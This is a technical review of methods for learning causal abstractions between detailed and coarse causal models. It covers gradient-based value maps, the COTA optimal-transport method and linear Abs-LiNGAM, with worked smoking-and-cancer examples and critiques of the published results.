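Here A_ij is the probability that detailed value j maps to coarse value i. Lowering the temperature T pushes each column of A closer to a single 1 with 0s elsewhere. If a column of W contains 0.3 and 0.1, the softmax gives 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.01 the column is practically (1, 0), the form a value map should have. But small changes in W then have almost no effect, so gradient descent gets no useful signal. In the paper's sensitivity tests, learning got worse at temperatures of 0.05 and below, and the main experiments use 0.1.

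The softmax guarantees that each column adds up to 1, but it does not make the map surjective. A second term in the loss takes care of that:

penalty = Σ over maps, Σ over rows of (1 − largest entry in the row)

A row that contains a 1 adds nothing. A row of zeros, meaning a coarse value that no detailed value maps to, adds 1. The whole loss is

L = λ · max over pairs of κ · JSD + penalty

where the maximum is the worst-case abstraction error, κ is an optional weight for each pair, and λ sets how much the error counts relative to the penalty. The main experiments use λ = 10. With a low λ the penalty dominates and the learned maps get worse.

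The penalty also discourages uninformative random maps, such as the pair of coin-toss maps for the two labs. Each map in that pair has a penalty of 1, because its two row maxima add up to 1 instead of 2. The penalty is less effective when there are more detailed values than coarse ones. If four values map to two, two decisive columns can bring the penalty to zero while the other two columns stay random.

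Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill each W with random starting values.
2. Compute the softmax matrices, the JSD for every pair, and the loss.
3. Adjust all the W matrices together by gradient descent, using the Adam optimiser, for 500 steps.
4. Repeat from 10 different random starts and keep the run with the lowest abstraction error.
5. Round the entries of the winning matrices to 0 or 1.

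The calculation is structured as a neural network, with the known distributions as fixed layers and the value maps as trainable layers. A map that belongs to two pairs appears twice with the same weights. But because the loss takes the maximum error over the pairs, the error part of the gradient at each step comes only from the pair with the largest error.

### Joint, sequential and independent learning

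Zennaro and colleagues compared this joint method with two simpler ones. One, the independent method, solves each pair separately. For the three pairs in the extended scenario, it trains six matrices, two copies of each map. It then combines the copies by picking, for each detailed value, the coarse value with the largest entry in either copy.

The sequential method takes the pairs in random order and freezes each map after learning it. If it starts with smoking and tar, it has only the cancer map left to learn from the second pair. Both maps in the third pair are then fixed, so the method can skip that pair, leaving its evidence unused. A bad order can also increase the error on a later pair. If the method starts with smoking and cancer, it may freeze a smoking map that swaps levels 0 and 1, because the error is only 0.02. No choice of tar map can then bring the smoking-to-tar error below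 0.10.

The comparison combines all four scenarios, with ten repetitions. Distance is again the sum of absolute differences from the best maps. The loss here is the sum of the JSDs over all pairs, although training minimises the largest one.

| Method | Distance | Loss | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.85 ± 0.64 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 8.12 ± 0.20 |
| Sequential | 1.45 ± 1.55 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 7.10 ± 0.41 |
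| Independent | 3.25 ± 2.06 | 0.50 ± 0.31 | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 3.74 ± 0.05 |

Mapping one detailed value to the wrong coarse value adds 2 to the distance, because it puts a 1 in the wrong place and leaves the right place without one. On average, the joint method therefore misplaces a little under half a value per run, the sequential method about 0.7 and the independent method about 1.6, out of roughly seven values.

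The joint method has a large advantage over independent learning, but its advantage over sequential learning is less certain because the losses are close and the spreads overlap widely. The clearest evidence for the joint method comes from the extended scenario, where all three methods reached a low loss but the joint method ended significantly closer to the best maps than either alternative (p < 0.05 in a Wilcoxon test). In the other scenarios, it did as well as the alternatives or better. The basic scenario cannot distinguish the methods because it has only one pair, so all three solve the same problem.

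The paper's running times, given without a unit, understate the computation the independent method needs. Zennaro and colleagues divided that method's time by the number of pairs to imitate a computer that solves them all in parallel. Solving the pairs one after another would take roughly 9 on the same scale, slightly longer than joint learning.

### What the surjectivity penalty prevents

The earlier example of a lower loss with less accurate maps came from a test of this penalty. Zennaro and colleagues retrained the joint method without the penalty on the v-structure scenario. It misplaced 2.5 of the eight detailed values on average, compared with 1.5 with the penalty. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in the loss (from 0.72 ± 0.08 to 0.68 ± 0.15) was well within the spread between runs.

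The scenario's probabilities explain how a worse map can have a lower loss. Averaged over the genetic factors, the detailed model gives cancer a probability of 0.64 when S = 0 and 0.32 when S = 1. The coarse model gives 0.10 when S′ = 0 and 0.34 when S′ = 1. The value 0.10 is far from both detailed probabilities, and a map that sends both smoking levels to S′ = 1 avoids using it. The paper's example of a smoking map learned without the penalty does this, leaving S′ = 0 unused. The information-loss measures also discourage such merging, but the penalty is simpler to compute and doesn't require reconstructing the detailed distribution.

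The same probabilities also show a problem with the benchmark. Changing S from 0 to 1 lowers the risk of cancer in the detailed model but raises it in the coarse model, so the best surjective map swaps the smoking codes. If 1 means "smoker" in both models, the map that serves as the ground truth turns smokers into non-smokers. Distance from this map still measures how well the algorithm minimises the loss, since the map has the lowest error of the 56, but a modeller who knows what the codes mean could reasonably reject the map.

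Zennaro and colleagues also tested weights on V-structure. They gave the smoking-to-cancer pair a weight of 2.4 and the other two pairs 0.3 each, which keeps the same total as three weights of 1 and so preserves the balance with the penalty. Because the loss uses the maximum of the weighted errors, another pair can affect the error term only if its error is more than eight times that of smoking to cancer. No deterministic surjective map brings the smoking-to-cancer error below 0.21, and a JSD cannot exceed 0.83, so once the maps are nearly deterministic the other two pairs have no effect. The fatigue map is then trained on little besides the penalty, which may be why the spread in the cancer-to-fatigue error grew from 0.01 to 0.06. With a weighted average, all three pairs would have continued to affect the error term.

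### Local optima and small tests

Gradient descent finds a local optimum, which may not be the best map, and the result depends on the random starting values. The 10 restarts reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the v-structure scenario, the unweighted joint method ended with average errors of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.15 on the three pairs, although the best candidate's largest error is only 0.21. This scenario probably accounts for most of the joint method's overall distance. If the combined figure of 0.85 is a plain average over the four scenarios, their distances add up to 3.4, and v-structure alone contributed about 3.0 in the penalty experiment, which used the same settings.

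So the method often missed the best of 56 candidates after 10 runs of 500 steps each, when scoring all 56 would have found it with far less computation. The same applies to the extended scenario, which has 432 candidates. Zennaro and colleagues had a good reason to keep the tests small, since they needed an exhaustive search to know the right answer. But the results give little indication of how the method performs where exhaustive search is impossible, which is the kind of problem it was designed for. They could have built a larger test with a known answer without much difficulty, by starting from a detailed model, choosing the value maps, and deriving a coarse model consistent with them.

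The synthetic experiments do support the narrower conclusion that sharing maps between pairs helps. The extended scenario shows this directly. Sharing helps because one pair constrains a map that another leaves almost free, and this reason does not depend on the size of the problem.

### Which assumptions later work dropped

The most restrictive assumption is that both models are fully known, since few real systems come with exact probabilities for every intervention. Even in the battery study, Zennaro and colleagues had to estimate the matrices from observed frequencies before learning, and the algorithm then treated the estimates as exact. They suggest learning the mechanisms and the abstraction together instead.

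Felekis and colleagues first removed this assumption with a method based on optimal transport. It works from samples of the observational and interventional distributions at both levels, but still needs both causal graphs and the intervention map ω. Their 2025 work on robustness also replaces discrete tables with additive-noise models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, so its values can be continuous.

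For linear models, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, learn the detailed model, the coarse model and the map between them from observational data alone. The method in *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026) belongs to a line of work that assumes still less. It requires no specified models, graphs or functional forms, no interventional data, and no observations recorded jointly at both levels. The paper's experiments use covariance matrices as inputs.

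All of these methods need some information about the coarse model or its variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) notes that the methods of Zennaro, Felekis and their colleagues require data or distributions from both levels. Kekić and colleagues (2024) learn the coarse model as well, from interventions on the detailed one. Without any information about the coarse model, there are usually several consistent abstractions, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* adds constraints to single one out.

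## Optimal transport: learning the map from samples

Felekis and colleagues call their transport-based method COTA (causal optimal transport of abstractions). It requires the two causal graphs, ω, a finite list of interventions, and samples from both models under each intervention. The samples don't have to be paired, so the two labs can have studied different patients. The method assumes that neither graph leaves out a common cause of its variables. It outputs a random map from low-level to high-level states.

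### Moving probability at least cost

Optimal transport began with a problem about earthworks that Gaspard Monge published in 1781. The problem is to find the map that turns one distribution of mass into another at the lowest total cost, where C(x, x′) is the cost of moving a unit of mass from x to x′. A map must send all the mass at x to the same place, so sometimes no map can turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the first lab sets smoking and tar together, do(S = 1, T = 1), and 60% of its patients get cancer, while the second lab sets smoking and 50% of its patients get cancer. A map must move the first lab's masses of 0.4 and 0.6 whole, so it can't produce the second lab's two masses of 0.5.

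Leonid Kantorovich's version of 1942 allows lumps to split. It looks for a transport plan P, a table whose row totals equal the first distribution and whose column totals equal the second. These totals are the plan's marginals. The best plan minimises ⟨C, P⟩, the sum of C(x, x′) P(x, x′) over the whole table. If changing a patient's cancer status costs 1 and keeping it costs nothing, the best plan for the two labs is:

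| | No cancer, coarse (0.5) | Cancer, coarse (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer, detailed (0.4) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cancer, detailed (0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The plan's transport cost is 0.1. Dividing each row of the plan by its total gives a random map that leaves patients without cancer unchanged and keeps patients with cancer in the cancer state with probability 5/6.

Finding the best plan is a linear programme, which becomes slow for large tables. Most applications therefore add an entropy term and minimise

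⟨C, P⟩ − ε H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P log P

Entropy is higher when a plan spreads its probability over more entries, so ε controls how much the plan blurs. The solution always has the form u(x) · exp(−C(x, x′)/ε) · v(x′), and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds u and v by repeated rescaling:

1. Fill a table with exp(−C/ε).
2. Multiply each row by whatever number gives it the right total.
3. Do the same for each column, which slightly upsets the rows.
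4. Repeat the two rescalings until all the totals are right.

Each round takes work proportional to mn for a table with m rows and n columns (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026, *PLOT*). In the example, ε = 1 changes the first row to 0.31 and 0.09 and the second to 0.19 and 0.41, which raises the transport cost to 0.28. With a very large ε, the rows approach 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, 0.3. In that limit, the coarse outcome is independent of the detailed one, so the map's output does not depend on its input.

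### One plan per intervention, then an average

COTA fits a separate plan for every pair of matched interventions and merges the plans afterwards:

1. Estimate the low-level distribution under each intervention i, and the high-level distribution under ω(i), from the frequencies in the samples.
2. Build a cost matrix from ω.
3. Sort the interventions into chains, in which each intervention extends the one before it. Doing nothing, do(S = 0) and do(S = 0, T = 1) form a chain.
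4. For each chain that cannot be made longer, find the plans P₁, …, P_N that minimise the objective below.
5. Average all the plans and divide each row of the average by its total.

The objective for one chain is

κ Σ ⟨C, P_n⟩ + λ Σ D(P_n, P_{n+1}) − μ Σ H(P_n)

The weights κ, λ and μ are non-negative and sum to 1. D, which Felekis and colleagues call the do-calculus term, uses a rule of causal inference to compare neighbouring plans in the chain. Each plan's marginals must exactly match its own pair of distributions.

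That exact fit means little. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* that a random map between any two distributions always exists, because the map can ignore its input and draw from the second distribution. The substantive condition is that one map must work for every intervention, which COTA's objective doesn't measure. The algorithm imposes this condition only by averaging the plans, and averaging can break a perfect fit.

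Suppose there are only two interventions, do(S = 1) and do(S = 1, T = 1), and ω maps both to do(S′ = 1). With the same cost as before, the plan for do(S = 1) leaves every patient's cancer status unchanged, since both models give cancer a probability of 0.5. The plan for do(S = 1, T = 1) has to change a sixth of the cancer patients from cancer to no cancer. The averaged map makes this change for about 9% of the cancer patients who have tar. It then predicts cancer with probability 0.46 under do(S = 1) and 0.54 under do(S = 1, T = 1), whereas the coarse model gives 0.5 for both.

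The paper's main theorem is that the objective is jointly convex in all the plans of a chain, and strictly convex if μ is above zero. Convexity means that a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, which is an advantage over learning value maps by gradient descent. Strict convexity means that there is only one best set of plans for given data and weights. The theorem does not cover the averaged map, which may have a higher abstraction error than some other map and may never use some of the high-level states. In a talk in May 2024, Felekis and colleagues listed the existence and uniqueness of the estimated map among the open problems, along with continuous data and hidden common causes.

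Convexity doesn't require separate plans in any case. If K is a single random map, p_i the low-level distribution under intervention i, and q_i its high-level counterpart, then consistency means p_i K = q_i for every i. These equations are linear in the entries of K. A linear programme could therefore minimise the average total variation over one shared map directly. (It would still need some cost to choose among maps that fit equally well.)

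The size of the cost matrix is a further limit. It has a row for every combination of low-level values, so twenty yes-or-no variables would need about a million rows.

### The do-calculus term

The idea behind D is sensible. In a model without hidden common causes, the distribution under an intervention follows from the observational one:

P(x | do(b)) = P(x) / Π P(b_k | parents of B_k)

for states x that agree with the intervention, and zero for all others. With half the population smoking, for example, the probability that somebody smokes, has tar and has cancer is 0.24. Dividing by the 0.5 share of smokers gives 0.48, the figure under do(S = 1). Distributions along a chain are related in this way at both levels, and separately fitted plans make no use of the relation.

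D applies the relation to the plans' marginals. It divides the row totals of one plan by the factors in the formula, which are themselves ratios of such totals, and measures the distance to the row totals of the next plan. It then does the same for the columns. But the constraints already set every row and column total equal to the sampled frequencies, so D has the same value for every allowed plan. It measures only how well the two labs' samples obey the formula. This also simplifies the convexity theorem. The published proof leaves out the factors, but the omission does no harm because a constant function is convex.

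In the problem as printed, then, λ can affect the plans only by leaving less weight for κ and μ, but the best plans depend only on the ratio μ/κ. Felekis and colleagues tried 1000 combinations of weights on a smoking, tar and cancer example. Errors were high where λ was close to zero, and the lowest error was at κ = 0.81, λ = 0.17 and μ = 0.02. They took this as evidence that the causal constraints help, but κ = 0.976, λ = 0 and μ = 0.024 has the same ratio and should give identical plans.

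So the experiment probably solved a slightly different problem from the one printed in the paper. If the solver met the marginals only approximately, D could influence them. D could also affect which plan the solver returns when μ is zero and several plans tie. Both effects differ from the one the paper describes, so the experiment is weak evidence for the term until somebody separates them.

In Approximate COTA, a variant described in an appendix, the term does have an effect. It compares neighbouring plans entry by entry instead of total by total. If the plan for do(S = 1) equals the smokers' part of the observational plan divided by the share of smokers, both plans translate smokers in the same way. Felekis and colleagues present the variant as a simplification that halves the number of constraints. The variant seems better than the original because it pushes the plans towards agreeing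 on a single map.

### A cost matrix for the two labs

Transport needs a cost for moving between states, and there is no obvious distance between a state of one model and a state of another. Felekis and colleagues derive one from ω:

C(x, x′) = |I| − (the number of interventions i such that x agrees with i and x′ agrees with ω(i))

where |I| is the number of interventions on the list. A low-level and a high-level state are close if they tend to occur under matching interventions.

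For the two labs, let the list contain no intervention, do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), with ω sending each to its obvious counterpart. Every pair of states agrees with doing nothing, which brings the cost down from 3 to 2. If the two states also have the same smoking value, they agree with one more intervention and the cost is 1. Tar makes no difference, so four rows are enough to show the matrix:

| Detailed state | Non-smoker, no cancer | Non-smoker, cancer | Smoker, no cancer | Smoker, cancer |
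|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, no cancer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-smoker, cancer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoker, no cancer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker, cancer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix matches smokers with smokers but contains no information about which cancer states correspond. Under do(S = 1), everybody smokes in both models, so every plan has a transport cost of 1. Keeping the cancer codes, swapping them and assigning them at random are therefore equally good.

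Among the tied plans, entropy smoothing selects the random assignment because it is the most spread out. This happens for every ε above zero, so reducing the smoothing doesn't help. Under do(S = 1), each smoker in the detailed model gets cancer in the coarse model with probability 0.5, whether or not they have cancer in the detailed one. Under do(S = 0), the probability for each non-smoker is 0.2. With little smoothing, the observational plan does the same within each group, and the average of the three plans is the earlier map that copies S and draws C′ at random. That map fits every intervention on this list but fails under do(C = 1).

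Heavier smoothing also damages the smoking part. At ε = 1, the observational plan moves 27% of the probability between smokers and non-smokers, and the averaged map turns about 9% of smokers into non-smokers. The best weights in the search above correspond to an ε of about 0.025, at which this effect is negligible, but the cancer column would still be random.

More interventions would fix the cost matrix. If the list also contains do(C = 0) and do(C = 1), the cost becomes 2 plus the number of mismatches between the two states on smoking and cancer. This is a Hamming distance plus a constant, with ω determining which codes match. With little smoothing, transport then recovers the correct map. But anyone who knows that do(C = 1) corresponds to do(C′ = 1) already knows how to translate the cancer codes. The ω-based cost is informative only about the variables whose translation ω already contains.

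The interventional data do contain the missing information. When the value maps had to be deterministic and shared, comparing the cancer rates under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1) was enough to recover the lost key. COTA loses that information because it fits each intervention separately with a random plan.

### Results on smoking and on LUCAS

Felekis and colleagues scored COTA on held-out pairs of interventions. In the small example, the detailed model is a chain of smoking, tar and cancer, and the coarse model leaves out tar. LUCAS is a larger simulated benchmark on lung cancer. Its detailed model, as used here, has eight variables, including anxiety, peer pressure, genetics and smoking. Its coarse model has environment, genetics and lung cancer. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon error over 50 repetitions. "Separate transport" fits each pair on its own, without smoothing or the do-calculus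 term. "Merged first" replaces all the distributions at each level with one intermediate distribution and then fits a single plan.

| Method | Cost | Small example | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTA | ω-based | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.287 ± 0.014 |
| COTA | Hamming | 0.087 ± 0.007 | 0.287 ± 0.014 |
| Separate transport | ω-based | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.306 ± 0.009 |
| Separate transport | Hamming | 0.093 ± 0.004 | 0.387 ± 0.002 |
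| Merged first | ω-based | 0.233 ± 0.142 | 0.294 ± 0.047 |
| Approximate COTA | ω-based | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.258 ± 0.003 |

On the small example, nearly all of the improvement comes from the cost function. Switching from the Hamming cost to the ω-based cost cuts the error by a factor of about eight. Replacing separate transport with COTA lowers it only from 0.013 to 0.010, a difference well within the spread. COTA also had a tuning advantage, since Felekis and colleagues searched 100 combinations of weights for it, while separate transport has no weights to tune.

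A map with low error can still translate patients badly. The intervention list for this example includes settings of smoking and tar together. Because ω must preserve order, if it sends do(S = 0) to do(S′ = 0), it must also send do(S = 0, T = 1) there. For that last pair, the two labs' numbers give cancer a probability of 0.6 in the detailed model and 0.2 in the coarse one. The correct map, which keeps each patient's cancer status, therefore has a total variation error of 0.4 on the pair. The map that copies S and draws C′ at random has zero error on every pair, including any that the test leaves out, provided the two models have the same share of smokers.

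The map that ignores cancer therefore scores better on this test, and the ω-based cost with smoothing leads towards that map. A Hamming cost that compares cancer with cancer keeps more information about the patients, and so it scores worse. This may well explain much of the gap between 0.010 and 0.087. A test that intervened on cancer would show whether it does.

On LUCAS, COTA has lower error than separate transport, but the errors are still large, and COTA performs equally well with either cost. No intervention on the list sets lung cancer in the coarse model, so the ω-based cost again contains no information about lung cancer. COTA's biggest gain is with the Hamming cost, where it lowers the error from 0.387 to 0.287. If the do-calculus term is constant, smoothing must have produced that gain. The methods hardly differ on Wasserstein distance. With the ω-based cost, COTA scores 0.044,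 separate transport 0.045 and merging first 0.044.

Approximate COTA has the lowest error in the LUCAS column (0.258), which is weak evidence that its term helps. It got that score when the objective measured the distance between plans with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared differences). With Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, it scored 0.285, almost the same as the original's 0.286.

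COTA can also divide each plan by its row totals before averaging, so that it averages maps instead of plans. This lowered the error on LUCAS from 0.287 to 0.263. On the small example, it barely changed the Jensen-Shannon error but raised the Wasserstein error from 0.011 to 0.171. A plan for do(S = 1) has no probability in the rows for non-smokers, so its map is undefined there and the algorithm has to fill in those rows. Averaging the plans first avoids this problem because rows without probability add nothing.

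The Hamming cost gives lower errors than the ω-based cost when there are few interventions. In a second version of the small example, the only interventions set tar to 0 or 1, and their high-level counterparts set cancer. COTA had an error of 0.241 with the Hamming cost and 0.278 with the ω-based one. Averaging maps instead gave 0.229 and 0.249, but separate transport with the Hamming cost also reached 0.229, so COTA was no better on this measure. It did better on Wasserstein distance, at 0.048 against 0.067 for the best separate fit. The same pattern appears in data on battery manufacturing, where the error was 0.220 with the Hamming cost and 0.379 with the ω-based one.

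Felekis and colleagues correctly explain that with so few interventions, most entries of the ω-based cost matrix are at or near the maximum, while a Hamming cost still distinguishes between states. But a Hamming cost helps only if the two labs happen to code their variables the same way, whereas the ω-based cost doesn't change when somebody relabels the values and updates ω to match.

### Transport methods since COTA

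The 2026 paper by Felekis and colleagues addresses two populations that have the same variables, causal graph and interventions, and differ only in some known mechanisms. An example is using a city hospital's trial to guide treatment in a rural region. The goal is to find one random map that carries every interventional distribution of the first population to its counterpart in the second, a requirement that COTA relies on averaging to meet. In the strictest version, the map acts on each variable separately and does not alter variables whose mechanisms are the same in both populations.

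Such a map may not exist even when each causal effect of interest carries over individually. The paper calls this the compatibility gap. When no exact map exists, the method learns an approximate one and uses its error to bound the effects in the second population. The paper describes COTA's maps as a special case of its own, since dividing each row of a transport plan by its total gives a random map. But the paper's setting involves no coarsening, and its learning algorithm is for linear models, so the method does not replace COTA for two labs with different variables.

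Other work changes which plans or costs are allowed. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) defines a Wasserstein distance that allows only plans that respect a causal graph. That would rule out some arbitrary matchings, but both distributions must follow the same graph, and an abstraction usually changes the graph. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) describes a form of transport that works when no distance is defined between points in different spaces. It matches pairs of points that are equally far apart within their own spaces, so it would need neither ω nor shared codes. For yes-or-no variables, however, swapping the codes leaves the distances within each space unchanged, so only the probabilities could show which code means "yes". The 2025 work on robustness by Felekis and colleagues uses Wasserstein distance for a different purpose,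 to limit how far the noise may be from its estimate.

Chang and colleagues apply optimal transport to neural networks. The rows of their transport plan are the variables of a hypothesised algorithm and the columns are parts of a network, so the plan resembles a soft variable map φ more than a map τ between states. To calculate the transport cost between a variable and a part of the network, they replace the variable's value with its value on another input, do the same to the part of the network, and measure how similarly the two outputs change. This avoids COTA's difficulty in finding a distance between two models, because the algorithm and the network produce the same kind of output.

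A large network has many parts that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and ordinary transport would assign each of them a share of the probability. When Chang and colleagues search across the layers of a language model, they therefore use unbalanced transport, which penalizes departures from the column totals instead of enforcing them. Ordinary transport was enough in a test on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The interventions it found agreed with the algorithm's predictions 99.3% of the time and took 4 seconds to find and test. A standard method that learns directions in the network by gradient descent reached 99.7% in 184 seconds.

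## Linear models: recovering the map from paired samples

COTA works from unpaired samples, so it has to infer which high-level state corresponds to which low-level one. Paired samples show this correspondence directly. If the two labs had examined some of the same patients, they could compare those patients' records to see how one lab's values translate into the other's. When the map is linear, estimating it from these pairs is an ordinary regression problem.

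For linear models, Massidda and colleagues use such pairs to learn both the map and the high-level model. They need no graph at either level, but they assume that the noise is non-Gaussian and that an exact abstraction exists.

### What consistency requires of a linear map

In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

X_j = Σ w_ij X_i + E_j

Here w_ij is the weight on the arrow from X_i to X_j. The map is also a weighted sum, τ(x) = Tᵀx, where the matrix T has a row for each low-level variable and a column for each high-level one. Massidda and colleagues call a low-level variable relevant to Y if it has a non-zero entry in Y's column, and irrelevant if its whole row is zero.

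They require the two models to agree under every hard intervention, which sets variables to constants. An experimenter sets Y in the low-level model by setting all the variables relevant to Y to any values whose weighted sum is the target. The paper's definition also allows every other low-level hard intervention, but the theory makes sense only if these have no high-level counterpart. Otherwise, setting tar would rule out even the two labs' abstraction. In *Frameworks for Representing and Learning Abstract Causal Models*, Massidda (2024) writes out an intervention map that covers only interventions on whole groups of relevant variables.

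Under this requirement, no low-level variable can be relevant to two high-level ones. Suppose X is relevant to both Y₁ and Y₂. Setting Y₁ means fixing X, which changes Y₂. If Y₁ does not cause Y₂, the high-level model predicts no change in Y₂, so the two models give different results. If Y₁ does cause Y₂, setting Y₂ instead fixes X and changes Y₁, even though setting an effect should not change its cause. This argument works only if fixing X actually changes the other variable, so Massidda and colleagues rule out effects that cancel as they pass through the low-level model and the map. Every such linear abstraction is therefore constructive. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that this might hold more generally under further assumptions.

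The low-level graph also determines the high-level arrows. A path between two relevant variables is direct if it passes only through irrelevant ones. For example, smoking → tar → cancer is direct if the high-level model leaves out tar. If even one variable in Y₁'s group has a direct path to a variable in Y₂'s group, there must be an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂. But if that arrow exists, every variable relevant to Y₁ must have a direct path to Y₂'s group.

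The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ breaks this rule if Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃. Changing X₁ while holding X₂ fixed changes Y₁ but not Y₂, whereas changing X₂ changes both. No choice of non-zero weights makes this abstraction consistent.

The rule for arrows also holds only if no paths cancel. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ raises X₄ by one unit through X₂ and lowers it by one unit through X₃. The high-level model keeps X₁ and X₄ and drops X₂ and X₃. It is exact without an arrow from X₁ to X₄, even though there are two direct paths between them.

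The block of Y contains its relevant variables and every irrelevant variable with a direct path to one of them. In a linear version of the two-labs example, tar belongs to cancer's block, so tar's noise becomes part of the high-level noise for cancer.

An irrelevant variable that affects two groups would belong to two blocks and make their high-level noise dependent. Tar would do this if it also caused shortness of breath. Massidda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the high-level model has no hidden common causes. The blocks are then disjoint, and one can list the low-level variables in causal order block by block, following the high-level order. Variables outside every block come last. They influence nothing the map uses, so adding or removing them makes no difference.

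### The condition on the weights

Besides the right order, an exact linear abstraction needs the right weights. For every pair of high-level variables Y_i and Y_j, with Y_i earlier in the order, the condition is

W_ij s_j = m_ij t_i, where s_j = (I − W_jj)⁻¹ t_j

The subscripts now refer to blocks:

- W_ij is the matrix of weights on the arrows from block i to block j, with a row for each source and a column for each target.
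- W_jj is the matrix of weights inside block j, and I is the identity matrix.
- t_j is the part of T's column for Y_j that covers block j, so it lists how much each variable in the block counts towards Y_j.
- s_j lists how much one extra unit of each variable in block j raises Y_j, including effects through other variables in the block.
- m_ij is the weight on the high-level arrow from Y_i to Y_j, or zero if there is no arrow.

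(The theorem in the paper's main text has s_i on the left-hand side, which is a misprint. The appendix has s_j.)

Each entry on the left side is the effect on Y_j of adding one unit to one variable in block i, through arrows that lead directly into block j. The matching entry on the right side is the effect the high-level model predicts, since the extra unit raises Y_i by that variable's entry in t_i, and each unit of Y_i raises Y_j by m_ij. Variables in block i must therefore affect Y_j in proportion to how much they count towards Y_i. Total cholesterol fails this condition because LDL and HDL count equally towards it but have opposite effects. If every high-level variable is an average and the blocks have no internal arrows, the condition reduces to the earlier theorem about averages, and m_ij equals an/m.

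Massidda and colleagues illustrate the condition with four low-level variables and a map that adds them in pairs, so Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃ + X₄. The high-level arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ has weight 1. Inside the first block, X₁ → X₂ has weight 1, so an extra unit of X₁ also adds a unit of X₂, which gives s₁ = (2, 1). The second block has no internal arrows, so s₂ = (1, 1). The condition is then W₁₂ s₂ = (1, 1), so each row of W₁₂ must add up to 1.

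The table compares a block of weights that passes with one that fails. The last two columns give the noise-free value of Y₂ under two low-level interventions that both set Y₁ to 4.

| Weights from X₁ to (X₃, X₄) | Weights from X₂ to (X₃, X₄) | W₁₂ s₂ | do(X₁ = 3, X₂ = 1) | do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 8 |

With the failing weights, Y₁ = 4 has no definite effect on Y₂, so changing m₁₂ would not make them pass. Arrows inside the target block also affect whether weights pass. If X₃ → X₄ also had weight 1, s₂ would be (2, 1), and the weights that pass in the table would give (2, 1.4) and fail.

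The condition puts only two equations on the four weights in W₁₂, so many low-level models share one high-level model. Massidda and colleagues use this freedom to generate test cases. They choose a high-level model, a map and the arrows inside each block, then draw random weights that satisfy the condition for the arrows between blocks. This gives them large tests with a known answer, which the experiments on discrete value maps lacked.

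### From a few pairs to both models

The learning method, Abs-LiNGAM, uses two datasets. One is a large set of low-level observations, and the other is a much smaller set of paired samples. The method has five steps:

1. Regress the high-level variables on the low-level ones in the paired samples. The coefficients are the estimate of T, with very small entries set to zero.
2. Apply T to every low-level observation, which produces a large high-level dataset.
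3. Run DirectLiNGAM, a causal discovery algorithm, on this dataset to find the high-level model.
4. Wherever the high-level graph has no path from Y_i to Y_j, forbid any path from a variable relevant to Y_i to one relevant to Y_j.
5. Run DirectLiNGAM on the low-level observations with these constraints to find the low-level model.

The regression needs few samples because paired observations have no error in this setting. Each high-level value is exactly a weighted sum of the low-level values, so each pair gives one linear equation for each column of T. Each column has d unknowns, one per low-level variable, so about d pairs are enough to solve for them. With fewer pairs, many matrices fit perfectly, and the regression cannot identify the right groups.

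If the high-level graph has no path from Y_i to Y_j, then no low-level variable in Y_i's group influences any variable in Y_j's group, provided that effects do not cancel. A path implies only that some variable in Y_i's group influences some variable in Y_j's group, without identifying which ones.

The first three steps yield the map and the high-level model, so someone who only wants the abstraction could stop there and skip the low-level search in step 5, the slowest part of the computation.

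However, no step checks that the map is consistent. If the high-level data recorded total cholesterol, the regression would correctly return LDL plus HDL, and the method would then fit a high-level model that cannot be right. The constraints in step 4 don't enforce the condition on the weights, so the three estimates need not form an exact abstraction. But Massidda points out that the condition can be used to test any two linear models and a map directly. Comparing W_ij s_j with m_ij t_i after step 5 would show how far the learned models are from consistency.

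### Why the noise must not be Gaussian

Observational data from a linear model with Gaussian noise usually don't determine the direction of every arrow. A small example shows why non-Gaussian noise helps. Let X = E₁ and Y = X + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are independent, exponentially distributed noise terms with mean 1.

Regressing Y on X, the causal direction, leaves the residual E₂, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives the coefficient ½ and leaves the residual (E₁ − E₂)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. Because exponential noise is never negative, this residual always lies between −Y/2 and Y/2, and its spread grows with Y. With Gaussian noise, uncorrelated sums are also independent, so both regressions would leave independent residuals.

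*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) turns this into an algorithm for any number of variables. By the Darmois-Skitovitch theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. So a variable has no causes inside the model exactly when it is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. The algorithm finds such a variable, subtracts its effect from the rest, and repeats the search on the residuals until it has ordered all the variables. Least squares then gives the weights.

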